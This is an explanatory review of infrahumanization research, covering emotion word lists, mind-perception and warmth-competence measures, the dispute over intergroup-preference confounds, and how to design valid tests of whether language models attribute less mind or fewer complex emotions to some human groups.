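# Do language models attribute less mind and fewer complex emotions to some human groups?

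## How psychologists measure the humanity people see in others

Infrahumanization is a mild, everyday form of dehumanization in which people credit an out-group (any group they do not belong to) with fewer complex emotions than their own group, the in-group, while still regarding everyone as human. A team of European psychologists proposed the idea in 2000, and researchers have since looked for it between nations, ethnic groups, religions, age groups and professions. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and could pick up the same habit. Researchers testing for this take most of their questions and word lists from studies of human judges.

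Suppose two men apply for the same job, give similar interviews and receive the same rejection letter. A judge reads both stories and ticks the emotions on a list that each man probably felt. The first man has a name common in the judge's own country, and the second has a name common among immigrants. The judge ticks anger, sadness, disappointment and shame for the first man, but only anger and sadness for the second. The judge accepts that the second man is suffering and shows no hostility towards him, but leaves out the feelings that require a person to think about himself and about what might have been.

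For *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Cuddy, Rock and Norton (2007) handed out questionnaires at a New Jersey train station two weeks after the hurricane struck the southern United States. Participants read an invented news story about a mother looking for her missing two-year-old. Some copies named her Tanesha Johnson and others Amanda Johnson, and the child's name changed to match. Participants then rated how strongly she felt seven simple emotions, such as fear and anger, and seven complex ones, such as grief, guilt and remorse. Across the 91 people analyzed, participants inferred weaker complex emotions when the mother belonged to the other racial group, but simple emotions showed no such gap. The gap in complex emotions was clear among the 29 Black and Latino participants, whom the researchers pooled. Among the 62 White participants, it was in the same direction but too small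 to distinguish from chance. People who inferred stronger complex emotions were also more likely to say they would volunteer for the relief effort.

### Primary and secondary emotions

Jacques-Philippe Leyens, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium, set out the theory with colleagues in *The emotional side of prejudice* (2000). They began by asking students in Louvain-la-Neuve and Tenerife what defines human nature. *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation* (Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues, 2004) reports that both groups put intelligence first, then "sentiment", then language. The French word *sentiment* covers feelings that only humans have. Few answers mentioned *émotion*, the word for feelings that humans share with animals.

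The theory's technical terms follow this everyday distinction. Primary emotions, such as fear, anger, surprise and pleasure, are ones people think other animals also have. Secondary emotions, such as hope, love, guilt and shame, are ones people think only humans have. When Demoulin and colleagues asked people in Belgium, Spain and the United States to rate emotion words in four languages, the lists agreed almost perfectly. Participants also thought of the uniquely human emotions as less intense, harder to see on a face, less dependent on outside causes, later to appear in life, and more closely tied to thought and morality. The ratings formed a continuum. The measure depends on what ordinary people believe, not on whether a dog can in fact feel guilt.

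Researchers need to check the emotion lists in each new setting. For a Russian version, Terskova and Agadullina (2022), in *The Role of Valence and Uniqueness of Emotions in the Context of Infrahumanization Theory*, started from 146 emotion words. The primary emotions on their final list (joy, fear, pain) were familiar, but the unpleasant secondary ones (gloating, pessimism, emptiness) were not.

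Demoulin and colleagues give several reasons for focusing on emotions, even though intelligence came first on the students' lists. A low-status group may find it hard to claim that it is more intelligent than a high-status one, but it can still claim deeper feelings. People also know they are not supposed to call other groups stupid, but they have no comparable rule about who feels nostalgia, so they have less reason to guard their answers about emotions.

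### Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards

The founding experiments compared Canary Islanders with mainland Spaniards, two groups with a history of mild friction. The islanders have lower status. Mainlanders see them as sociable but incompetent, while islanders see mainlanders as competent but unsociable. Leyens, Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues (2001) reported three studies in *Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions to ingroups and outgroups*. The first found that people in both groups attributed more of the pleasant secondary emotions to their own group. The second found the same for unpleasant ones. In the third, participants saw no emotion words and instead estimated the averages of two sets of numbers that supposedly stood for characteristics of the two groups. They were again reluctant to attribute secondary emotions to the other group.

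In the second study described by Demoulin and colleagues, participants received 26 words: primary emotions, secondary (more complex) emotions, "talent", "intelligence", and some filler traits related to warmth and competence. Half of them picked about a dozen words typical of their own group, and the other half did the same for the out-group. Islanders and mainlanders both picked more secondary emotions for their own group but spread the primary emotions evenly. Mainlanders also attributed far more intelligence to their own group, whereas islanders rated the two groups as equal. So both groups denied complex emotions to the other, but only the mainlanders, who had higher status, denied the other group intelligence.

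Those were direct tests, which ask people openly about a group. An indirect test infers the attitude from something else, such as reaction times. In four experiments that Demoulin and colleagues summarize, participants used two keys to sort group names and emotion words. They were 41 to 162 milliseconds faster when their own group shared a key with secondary emotions and the out-group shared one with primary emotions than when the pairing was reversed. Reaction times alone cannot show whether a faster response came from linking "us" with hope or from linking "them" with fear.

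A sceptic might reply that people just say nicer things about their own side, a habit known as intergroup preference. This is why the theory needs unpleasant secondary emotions as well as pleasant ones. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Emotion | Example | If judges only favour their own group | If judges infrahumanize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant primary | Happiness | More for the in-group | Equal |
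| Unpleasant primary | Fear | More for the out-group | Equal |
| Pleasant secondary | Hope | More for the in-group | More for the in-group |
| Unpleasant secondary | Guilt | More for the out-group | More for the in-group |

If people attribute more hope to their own group than to another, they may see the other group as less human or may simply prefer their own. Guilt, shame and resentment should help distinguish these explanations, because people who merely prefer their own group should attribute such unpleasant emotions more to the other group. This test is now in dispute, since Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) argue in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* that guilt is unpleasant to feel but reflects well on the person who feels it, so people could also attribute it to their own group out of preference.

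Demoulin and colleagues also expect the gap to widen as people identify more strongly with their group, and to appear even between groups that are not in conflict. Both expectations matter for any attempt to reproduce the effect in a new kind of judge, such as a language model.

### The infrahumanization index

The theory is about a difference between two differences, and a single number can express it:

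(S_in − S_out) − (P_in − P_out)

Here S is the mean rating of secondary emotions, P is the mean rating of primary emotions, and the labels "in" and "out" mark the group. In the example of the two rejected applicants, suppose the judge rates each emotion from 1 to 5. The in-group applicant averages 4.0 on disappointment and shame and 4.2 on anger and sadness. The out-group applicant averages 3.0 and 4.0. The index is (4.0 − 3.0) − (4.2 − 4.0) = 0.8. A positive value means that the out-group's ratings fall further below the in-group's on secondary emotions than on primary ones. If the judge had also rated the out-group applicant a full point below the in-group applicant on anger and sadness, the index would be zero. The judge would then be attributing less of both kinds of emotion to him, which may well be a prejudice but is not infrahumanization.

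Many papers test this double difference statistically, as an interaction, without reporting the index. Some skip the subtraction. Mosso and Russo (2019), in *The Perception of Instability and Legitimacy of Status Differences Enhances the Infrahumanization Bias*, gave 429 Italian students short stories about the successes and setbacks of either an Italian or an African immigrant and had them tick the emotions the character felt. On average, students ticked 1.27 unpleasant secondary emotions for Italians and 0.26 for immigrants, compared with 1.15 and 1.00 unpleasant primary emotions. Pleasant emotions showed no gap between the groups. Mosso and Russo built their index from secondary emotions alone, which makes little difference here because the gap in primary emotions was so small.

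In *Effects of minimal grouping on implicit prejudice, infrahumanization, and neural processing*, Simon and Gutsell (2019) assigned 62 White students to one of two meaningless groups, the Asteroids and the Comets, each made up of Black and White faces. Students picked an average of 0.77 secondary emotions for their own group and 0.53 for the other, a statistically significant difference. But the interaction between group and emotion type was not significant (p = .71), and Simon and Gutsell acknowledge that the students may have given the out-group fewer emotions of all kinds. A study of a language model that reports secondary emotions but not primary ones can't rule out the same explanation.

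Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that a judge may attribute shame or resentment to a disadvantaged group because of what has happened to it, without holding any view about its essence. Giving both people the same job rejection removes much of this problem but not all of it, because a judge may still assume that an immigrant has had more rejections before and has come to expect them.

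### Agency and experience

Mind attribution, which covers more than emotions, means judging how much mental capacity a person, group or thing has. The standard account of it comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which is based on 2,399 online surveys. Participants compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a grown woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a dog, a frog, a robot and God. Each survey covered one capacity or one personal judgment. For example, participants judged whether a girl was more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

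The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found that the 18 capacities formed two clusters. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy, and it accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and it accounted for another 8%. Participants saw God as having a lot of agency and very little experience.

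The clusters also correlated with different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22), while how painful it would be to harm the character correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). If the same holds between human groups, people will see a group they consider low in agency as less responsible and less fit to make decisions, and harm to a group they consider low in experience will seem to matter less. This may not hold, because Gray and colleagues compared people with frogs, robots and God, and included no ethnic or national groups. Differences between groups such as Spaniards and Moroccans are far smaller than those between a woman and a frog, and may not fall along the same two dimensions.

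### Animal-like and machine-like

Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, distinguished two senses of humanness by what humans are compared with. The first consists of attributes that set humans apart from animals, which Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, list as civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity. To deny people these attributes is to see them as animal-like. The second, which Haslam calls human nature, sets humans apart from objects and machines and includes emotionality, warmth, openness and depth. People who seem to lack these qualities come across as cold and automatic.

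In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* notes that Haslam's pair resembles the agency and experience pair. People seen as animal-like are thought to lack self-control and planning, while people seen as machine-like are thought to lack feeling. Haslam's list of human nature traits also includes "agency", but this trait differs from the cluster that Gray and colleagues gave that name.

### Warmth and competence

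The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues developed the stereotype content model to explain stereotypes, and researchers later used it to study dehumanization. It holds that people judge groups by their warmth (whether they mean well) and their competence (whether they can act on their intentions). People tend to see groups that compete with their own as cold, and high-status groups as competent. Many stereotypes are therefore mixed. For example, rich people are often seen as competent and cold, and elderly people as warm and incompetent.

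The model is relevant to dehumanization because a few groups score low on both counts. Vaes and colleagues describe brain-imaging work in which the medial prefrontal cortex, a region usually active when people think about other people, responded less to such groups, for example homeless people and drug addicts. This suggests that observers think less about what is going on in those people's minds. But activity in one brain region is little evidence of which feelings or capacities the observers would deny those people if asked.

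### Where the measures agree and where they part

Li, Leidner and Castano (2014), in *Toward a Comprehensive Taxonomy of Dehumanization*, tried to combine Haslam's two senses of dehumanization with mind perception and the stereotype content model, and there is a case for doing so. People may treat a group stereotyped as cold and competent as machine-like, because they see its members as clever and able to plan but not very emotional. A group seen as able to suffer but unable to plan fits Haslam's animal-like sense. Vaes and colleagues add that different measures often identify the same target groups.

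However, a group's perceived warmth and competence are only loosely related to whether others infrahumanize it. In the Spanish studies, mainlanders saw islanders as warm but incompetent, and islanders saw mainlanders as competent but cold, yet each side denied the other secondary emotions.

Secondary emotions also fit poorly into the other frameworks. Pride and embarrassment belong to the experience cluster along with hunger and fear, so a judge who denies a group only the subtler feelings could still give it a fairly high experience score. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues report studies in which participants denied secondary emotions to both animal-like and machine-like groups, so a low score does not show which of Haslam's two kinds of denial is at work. A high score can also mislead. Women are traditionally stereotyped as emotional, so a judge who is only repeating that stereotype may seem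 to grant them extra humanity on an emotion measure.

For these reasons, a finding on one measure does not carry over to another without further evidence. The broader term "differential humanization" covers any pattern in which a judge systematically attributes more mind or more complex emotion to some human groups than to others, whether or not the judge belongs to any of them.

### Language models as judges

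Developers first train a language model only to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The result, called a base model, continues whatever document it is given, so it may respond to a questionnaire by filling in an answer or by writing more questions. Developers then use alignment training, with methods such as training on example conversations and on ratings of the model's answers, to shape the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a model that has had alignment training.

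Alignment training teaches models to refuse some questions. Asked which of two nationalities feels less guilt, a model may decline to answer and explain that emotions do not depend on nationality. This is a sensible reply to a user, but it is hard for a researcher to score. Refusals should not be counted as zeros, and dropping them can distort the average if a model refuses more often for some groups than for others. Identical scores are also hard to interpret, because they could mean that the model treats the groups alike or only that it has been trained to answer direct questions about groups that way.

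The index is also hard to apply to a language model because it requires an in-group. A model has no home region as a Canary Islander does, and it was trained on text by both islanders and mainlanders. Researchers can leave out the in-group and compare human groups with each other, which measures differential humanization. Alternatively, they can supply an in-group with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a member of some group. This makes the index computable, but the answers may then reflect what the model has learned about how members of that group talk, which may not match how it treats the same groups without a persona.

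When a person ticks "shame" on a questionnaire, psychologists usually treat the tick as a report, accurate or not, of the person's impression. A model's rating cannot be read the same way. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software selects one of them. The same question may produce a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, and reordering the options can change the answer again. It is an open question whether anything inside the model amounts to a view about what immigrants feel, but the experiments do not depend on the answer. Researchers can treat the ratings as behaviour by asking many times, varying the names and wording, and looking for a gap between groups that persists.

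## The dispute over whether people deny complex emotions to out-groups

If a language model consistently attributes more guilt, hope and nostalgia to one group than to another, however researchers word the question, it may be portraying the second group as less fully human. It may also just be describing the first group more favorably, because people associate many of the complex emotions on psychologists' lists with kindness. Psychologists disagree about which explanation fits the results from human judges, and their disagreement affects any study that uses their word lists to test a model.

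### Kind emotions and pleasant emotions

Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, and her colleagues raised the objection that guilt reflects well on people. In *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) call an emotion prosocial if people associate it with kindness and antisocial if they associate it with unkindness.

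Sixty people rated 54 emotion words from 0 to 100 on how unique the emotion is to humans, how pleasant it is, and how kind someone who regularly feels it is likely to be. Remorse and guilt both scored 53 for kindness, just above the midpoint, but only 34 and 25 for pleasantness. Anger scored 23 for kindness and 18 for pleasantness. So a study that compares guilt and remorse with anger and disgust is comparing emotions linked to kinder people with emotions linked to less kind people, as well as secondary emotions with primary ones.

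A worked example shows how much this can matter. Take a judge who denies nobody's humanity but prefers their own group. The judge rates every prosocial emotion one point higher for the in-group and every antisocial emotion one point higher for the out-group. The researcher's list has six secondary emotions, four prosocial and two antisocial, and six primary emotions, two prosocial and four antisocial. The average differences between the groups are then:

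Secondary emotions: (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Primary emotions: (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33

The infrahumanization index is 0.33 − (−0.33) = 0.67, and this positive result comes entirely from favouritism. If both lists had three prosocial and three antisocial words, both differences would be zero, and so would the index.

Balanced lists still detect a real effect. If the same judge also rates every secondary emotion half a point lower for the out-group, the balanced lists give an index of 0.5, which is the amount denied, while the unbalanced lists give 1.17.

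### Thirteen experiments with kind and unkind emotions

Enock and colleagues ran 13 preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. Each had 130 participants, for a total of 1,690. Six out-groups appeared in two experiments each: Muslims (judged by Christians), people with criminal convictions, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored social distancing rules during the Covid-19 pandemic, and people who deny climate change. The researchers chose groups that participants were likely to look down on because earlier work suggested that infrahumanization would be strongest toward such groups. Participants rated how strongly members of each group feel 16 emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

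The first six experiments used words like those in earlier studies, with disillusion, regret, melancholy and remorse as the unpleasant secondary emotions. The next six replaced these with arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn, and replaced the unpleasant primary emotions, such as fear and sadness, with unkind ones, such as anger and hostility. The two sets of secondary words were about equally unpleasant, with average pleasantness scores of 29 and 28, but the second set scored lower on kindness (27, compared with 48 for the first).

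When Christians judged Muslims, this change reversed the result. Christians rated their own group higher on the set with remorse (56.5 against 52.1) but rated Muslims higher on the set with arrogance (53.2 against 45.6). Infrahumanization theory predicts higher ratings for the in-group on both sets, because all eight emotions are secondary. In all six settings, participants rated the out-group's prosocial emotions as weaker than their own group's and its antisocial secondary emotions as stronger. They also placed every out-group lower than their own on a picture scale running from an ape to a modern human, so the missing effect can't be explained by participants seeing the groups as equally human.

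The thirteenth experiment used groups with no history. Participants estimated the number of dots in a series of images, and the researchers then told them they were either "spatial-estimators" or "object-estimators". Participants still rated their own group higher than the other group on prosocial secondary emotions (63.1 against 56.0) and lower on antisocial secondary emotions (44.6 against 50.0).

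The published averages can be turned into an index for each experiment, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Out-group | Index with the earlier kind of words | Index with kind and unkind words |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.5 | −0.8 |
| People with criminal convictions | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Child molesters | 4.9 | −5.8 |
| Opponents of vaccination | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| People ignoring distancing rules | −8.8 | −9.4 |
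| Climate change deniers | 2.2 | −14.1 |
| Arbitrary group | No experiment | −1.5 |

With the new words, no index is reliably above zero, and the indices for child molesters, people ignoring distancing rules and climate change deniers are reliably below it. A negative index would mean that participants saw the out-group as more human than their own group, which is hard to believe of child molesters. Stereotypes and circumstances are a better explanation. Enock and colleagues point out that people who believe in climate change may well be angry and irritated about it, which raises the in-group's score on primary emotions. Something similar probably happened in the first experiment on social distancing, since people who stay at home during a pandemic have good reason to feel frightened and lonely. People who kept to the rules scored 73.2 on fear, loneliness, sadness and nervousness, and those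 who ignored them scored 35.1.

The first column of the table also raises a problem for the critics. The 60 people in the first step gave the secondary and primary words in those six experiments nearly the same average kindness ratings, 58.9 and 60.7, so a surplus of kind secondary words can't explain the four positive values. Those values may reflect a weak form of infrahumanization or the meanings of particular words. In the later experiments, the kind primary words, such as love and friendliness, were kinder on average (81) than the kind secondary words, such as hope and humility (69), which would lower the index a little. The reversal on arrogance and contempt doesn't depend on this imbalance and is the stronger evidence against the theory.

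Enock and colleagues did not compare nationalities, races or genders in any of their seven settings, and they used only direct questions. They suggest that people may not attribute contempt or schadenfreude to a low-status group, such as homeless people, because these feelings imply looking down on someone. Bitterness or envy might be better antisocial emotions to test for such a group.

### The word lists in 152 earlier studies

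Bunce and colleagues, a team that includes Over, checked how many earlier studies had this problem. They asked 600 people to rate 250 emotion words, 200 for humanness, 200 for kindness and 200 for pleasantness, and applied the ratings to the word lists from 152 studies in 84 papers. The secondary emotions were rated kinder than the primary ones in 121 studies (79.6%), and the primary emotions were rated kinder in 25 (16.5%). Only six studies had no detectable imbalance. In the ten most cited papers, 21 of the 22 studies had kinder secondary emotions.

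This way of counting is fairly broad. With 200 raters, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and a study that separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions could count as confounded even if only one of those two groups of emotions was imbalanced. Still, the average difference was 0.65 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

In the 25 studies with the opposite imbalance, preference for the in-group would lower the index, so the confound can't explain any infrahumanization in their results. Vaes and colleagues cite one of these studies, an oxytocin experiment by De Dreu and colleagues, as evidence that people given the hormone humanized their in-group more than the out-group.

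Bunce and colleagues also tested what the choice of words does to the result. They asked 140 right-wing Christians in Britain to rate Christians and Muslims on two lists from earlier studies, the one with the largest imbalance in kindness and the one with the smallest:

| List and emotion type | Christians | Muslims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least balanced, secondary | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
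| Least balanced, primary | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| Best balanced, secondary | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
| Best balanced, primary | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

The same people answered both lists, but the index was 8.9 points with the least balanced list and 0.4 with the most balanced one. With the more balanced list, participants still attributed more emotion to Christians, but the gap was about the same for both types of emotion.

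This experiment compared only two extreme lists and one pair of groups. In the least balanced list, about seven of the ten secondary emotions were pleasant, compared with about five of the ten primary ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of kindness from that of pleasantness. A reviewer had argued that the two were hardly distinct, because their ratings correlate at 0.86 across the 250 words. The authors replied that height and weight also correlate but are different things. The earlier swap of remorse for arrogance is better evidence, because it changed kindness but barely changed pleasantness.

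### Children's views of gender-nonconforming peers

In *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation*, Hui and Kung (2026) used Bunce and colleagues' ratings to choose their words. They tested 235 children aged 9 to 12 in Hong Kong. Each child heard about four imaginary children: a boy and a girl with interests typical of their own gender, and a boy and a girl with interests typical of the other. The gender-nonconforming girl, for example, liked toy guns and trucks and played with boys.

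The children rated how often each peer felt four primary emotions (happiness, surprise, fear and sadness) and four secondary ones (pride, hope, regret and guilt), on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always). In the adult ratings, the two lists differed in humanness but not significantly in kindness or pleasantness.

The children attributed secondary emotions almost equally to conforming and nonconforming boys and girls. Conforming boys averaged 1.38 and nonconforming boys 1.36, while conforming girls averaged 1.39 and nonconforming girls 1.41. Both differences were 0.03 standard deviations. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 13 times more likely under the hypothesis of no reduction in secondary emotions than under the alternative.

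The children did attribute more primary emotion to nonconforming boys than to conforming boys (1.75 against 1.63), and less to nonconforming girls than to conforming girls (1.66 against 1.78). They seem to have thought that children who like dolls and kitchen sets are more emotional. If conforming peers count as the in-group, these averages give an index of 0.14 for boys and −0.14 for girls. A researcher who saw only the figure for boys might report slight infrahumanization, even though the children rated the two groups of boys almost the same on secondary emotions.

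In an earlier study, Hui and Kung found that children of this age rated gender-nonconforming peers as more animal-like and used fewer mental-state words to describe them. The new result may mean that these are separate forms of dehumanization, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers did not preregister the new study. They relied on ratings, mostly from Western adults, of which emotions are uniquely human, and did not check whether children in Hong Kong see those emotions the same way. They also left out strongly antisocial emotions such as contempt, which they thought might be too difficult for the children.

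### Which replies answer the criticism

Vaes and colleagues defend dehumanization research by arguing that dehumanization is relative, so a person can see a group as less human without denying it every human quality, and that it need not be literal. These points answer critics who observe that hateful propaganda often calls its victims treacherous or corrupt, words that make sense only for humans, but they don't solve the problem with the word lists. The infrahumanization index is already a relative measure, and in the worked example it still came out at 0.67 for a judge who denied nobody's humanity.

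Vaes and colleagues' more relevant claim is that people also dehumanize groups they like, such as sexualized women. If people like a group and still attribute less humanity to it, general dislike can't be the reason. But people can like a group without thinking its members are especially kind, so a study that uses emotion words would still need balanced lists.

They also argue that dehumanization predicts helping and violence beyond what dislike predicts. This supports their case only if the measure of dehumanization isn't also measuring something like perceived kindness. Asking people how much they like a group may not reveal a belief that its members are cruel or arrogant, and that belief could affect behaviour. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) reached a similar conclusion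 about character traits, and a separate study by Enock and Over reached one about emotions and intentions to help. However, *Normative dehumanization and the ordinary concept of a true human* (2023) reports four studies in which one form of dehumanization was distinct from dislike and uniquely predicted hostility between groups. These results support the broader idea of dehumanization but don't show that people deny anyone complex emotions.

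The most direct reply came from Vaes (2023), in *Dehumanization after all*. It responded to *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* (Enock, Flavell and colleagues, 2021), which had made the same criticism of research on character traits. Vaes had participants rate many traits for how typical they were of a group and how human they were, rather than sorting a few traits into human and less human ones, and then correlated the two ratings for each participant. After controlling for the traits' desirability, Vaes still found dehumanization beyond intergroup preference. This answers the criticism for traits, but showing the same for infrahumanization would require repeating the study with emotions.

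Vaes and colleagues concede that Over has exposed "an important weakness" in measures built on lists of human characteristics. They recommend testing the words beforehand for the groups and setting being studied, or avoiding words altogether. In their own experiments, they recorded brain activity while people looked at human faces and occasional doll-like ones. In almost all of the studies, brain responses to the dolls and the human faces differed less when the faces belonged to an out-group. This measure avoids the confounds of word lists, but it can't show which emotions people deny to others.

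Infrahumanization and preference may work together, as Ma and Parkinson (2025) suggest in *Effectiveness of Perceiving Normal and Extreme Outgroups' Bivalent Emotions in Reducing Infrahumanisation*. They had 88 British participants judge either Uzbeks or drug addicts. Participants attributed antisocial emotions more strongly than prosocial ones when the emotions were not uniquely human, and this pattern was stronger for drug addicts. However, Ma and Parkinson had not predicted this result, and they compared two out-groups with each other rather than an out-group with an in-group.

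The evidence casts doubt on many of the classic findings, though Bunce and colleagues state that they have not falsified the theory. People clearly attribute different emotions to different groups, but it is much less clear that they deny out-groups complex emotions because they see those emotions as uniquely human.

### What a valid test on a language model needs

This confound can arise in a model with no in-group if the model associates one group with kinder emotions than another, which it could learn from the way people write about them. Alignment training could push the result the other way. A model trained to speak warmly about minorities may attribute more compassion and less contempt to them than to the majority. With the unbalanced list from the worked example and the majority as the comparison group, the index would then be −0.67, and the model would seem to treat minorities as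 especially human.

The secondary and primary lists therefore need to match in both kindness and pleasantness. Pleasantness needs its own check because Terskova and Agadullina found that it affected how Russian participants grouped emotions even when they were rating human uniqueness. Bunce and colleagues offer a free spreadsheet that compares lists drawn from their 250 words, but the ratings come from English speakers, so a test in another language needs new ratings. Rare words are also worth leaving out, since fewer than 75% of Bunce and colleagues' participants knew "schadenfreude", for example. A model can rate hundreds of emotions, so researchers could also use Vaes's method and check whether the model attributes the more uniquely human emotions to a group less often.

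Studies still need primary emotions as a control when the list of secondary emotions is balanced. With Bunce and colleagues' better list, only the similar gap in primary emotions showed that the result wasn't infrahumanization. Researchers should report the averages for each group and emotion type as well as the index, because the index can change when only the primary emotions do, as it did for the boys in Hong Kong.

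A test that uses names to indicate groups needs several names for each group. A single name may suggest an age, a social class or a famous person as well as an ethnicity, and a model may have seen it mostly in one kind of text. Asking about the same name a thousand times gives a precise result for that name but doesn't show whether the result holds for the group. The estimate of uncertainty should therefore reflect the number of names as well as the number of answers.

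Finally, researchers have to state the comparison group, because the index changes sign when the groups are swapped. They might compare immigrants with citizens, with another immigrant group, or with a person whose background the prompt doesn't mention. Ma and Parkinson's participants rated Uzbeks more favourably than drug addicts, but also more favourably than the average person, so even a supposedly neutral baseline can affect whether a group seems to be rated unfavourably.

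## Rating scales for mind, warmth and competence

The most direct way to learn how a model judges people is to give it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for human participants. Anyone can read the questions, repeat them with a newer model and compare its answers with human ones. Researchers have given models scales for mind attribution and scales for warmth and competence. The mind scales more closely measure whether a model attributes a full inner life to someone, but researchers have used only the warmth and competence scales to compare human groups.

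### Sixteen targets, four of them human

A 2026 preprint, *Machine Theory of Mind*, reports 185,120 ratings of mental capacity by large language models. The researchers paired 16 targets with 65 capacities, which came from Gray and colleagues' surveys and from two sets by the psychologist Bertram Malle. Each prompt made one claim, for example that a rabbit can experience joy, and the models rated how true it was from 0 to 7. The researchers collected 178 ratings for each of the 1,040 prompts.

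The human targets were an adult, a three-year-old, a newborn and a patient in a coma. The other targets were a chimpanzee, a rabbit, a jellyfish, a computer, a present-day robot, a robot in 2075, Coca-Cola, a city council, Belgium, God, an alien and a zombie.

As in Gray and colleagues' study, the capacities formed clusters. The first contained emotions, joy and consciousness, and the second contained memory, reasoning and having goals, which roughly match experience and agency. But the models' answers separated the capacities less sharply than people's do, and they grouped physical pain and panic with seeing and hearing in a third cluster, whereas Gray and colleagues had found pain, fear and joy together. A model might rate two human groups as equally capable of feeling pain but not equally capable of feeling joy, and a single experience score would obscure that difference.

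The study can't show whether models make such distinctions between groups, because its targets don't vary by race, nationality, wealth or housing. A lower agency rating for the newborn than for the adult would be accurate, since newborns can't plan. Humans averaged only 0.13 points above animals, probably because the four human targets included a newborn and a coma patient. Their odds of receiving a rating of 6 or more were 1.61 times those of animals, but the supporting information for *Machine Theory of Mind* gives two different margins of error for this figure, and only one of them rules out equal odds.

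For 322 of the 1,040 prompts, the answers also ranged all the way from 0 to 7, so a single answer is not very informative. The average of 178 answers was almost perfectly reproducible, with a reliability of 0.997 out of 1, partly because the targets differ so much that they are easy to rank the same way each time. Two adults who differ only in nationality would probably score much closer together, and 178 answers might not be enough to tell them apart.

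In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) switched off models' safety training to see how the models' mind attribution changed. They, too, treated humans as a single category.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have asked a model to rate the agency and experience of people who differ in race, disability, housing status or nationality. A researcher could run this experiment cheaply by describing a 40-year-old man with a sister, a bad knee and a liking for football, then changing one detail at a time. He might rent a flat in one version and sleep in a shelter in another. In other pairs, only his name or country of birth would differ.

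A model asked whether the man can feel pain will presumably give the top rating every time, because all the candidates are ordinary adults. Ratings could differ more on questions of degree, such as how much a burn would hurt him, how far ahead he plans or how well he resists temptation. Alternatively, the model could compare two men directly, as Gray and colleagues' participants compared their characters. The options would include "no difference", and the model would be given each pair in both orders.

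Some differences in ratings would be accurate. A wheelchair user with a spinal injury may feel less pain in the legs, so the researcher should choose disabilities that leave the rated capacities intact. The questionnaire also needs a few positive qualities unrelated to the mind, such as good looks. If the ratings for the man in the shelter drop as much on looks as on planning and pain, the model may simply be describing him less favourably overall. Lower ratings only on planning and self-control would resemble Haslam's animal-like form of dehumanization, and lower ratings only on feeling would resemble the machine-like form.

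### Ratings of sexual and gender minorities

Studies do compare human groups on warmth and competence. StereoMap, a 2023 study by Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, turned Fiske's survey questions into prompts about nearly 100 overlapping groups. It found that models' ratings correlated with human ones, although the human surveys available for comparison included only 23 groups. None of those surveys included nonbinary people, lesbians, bisexual people or heterosexual people, so Ostrow and Lopez (2025) ran their own when they built on StereoMap in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*.

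One study asked 97 people and three models about seven groups in August 2024. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2, all now several generations old. In one task, they rated from 1 to 5 how well society thinks words such as "sincere" and "capable" describe each group. People rated nonbinary people lowest on competence, followed in ascending order by women, bisexual people, gay men, lesbians, heterosexual people and men. They rated women highest on warmth. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 produced much the same pattern, while Gemini tended to rate a group high on one dimension and low on the other. Across the study's tasks, both people and models described nonbinary and bisexual people most negatively.

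The models' average ratings differed only modestly between groups, all falling between 3 and 4, while the human averages ranged from 2 to 4. The models rated every group more favourably than people did but ranked the groups in a similar order, especially on competence. A researcher who checked only whether a model describes nonbinary people favourably would therefore find nothing wrong.

Refusals complicated the testing throughout. In pilot tests, Gemini declined about a third of the prompts, so Ostrow and Lopez turned off its safety settings, but they still needed alternative wordings to get enough ratings from it. In another task, participants picked the word that best described a group. People could choose "cold" as well as "warm", but the models generally wouldn't use the negative words, so Ostrow and Lopez gave them only the positive ones. This restriction will make a model look kinder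 than a person who has the same associations but can also choose negative words. It can't explain the models' higher scores in the rating task, where people and models both rated positive words.

When people described nonbinary people in their own words, they most often used "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". GPT-3.5's most frequent words were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". These may be socially desirable answers, but "empathetic" implies sensitivity to other people's feelings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model attributes less rich minds to nonbinary people.

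### Ratings of people from 34 Chinese regions

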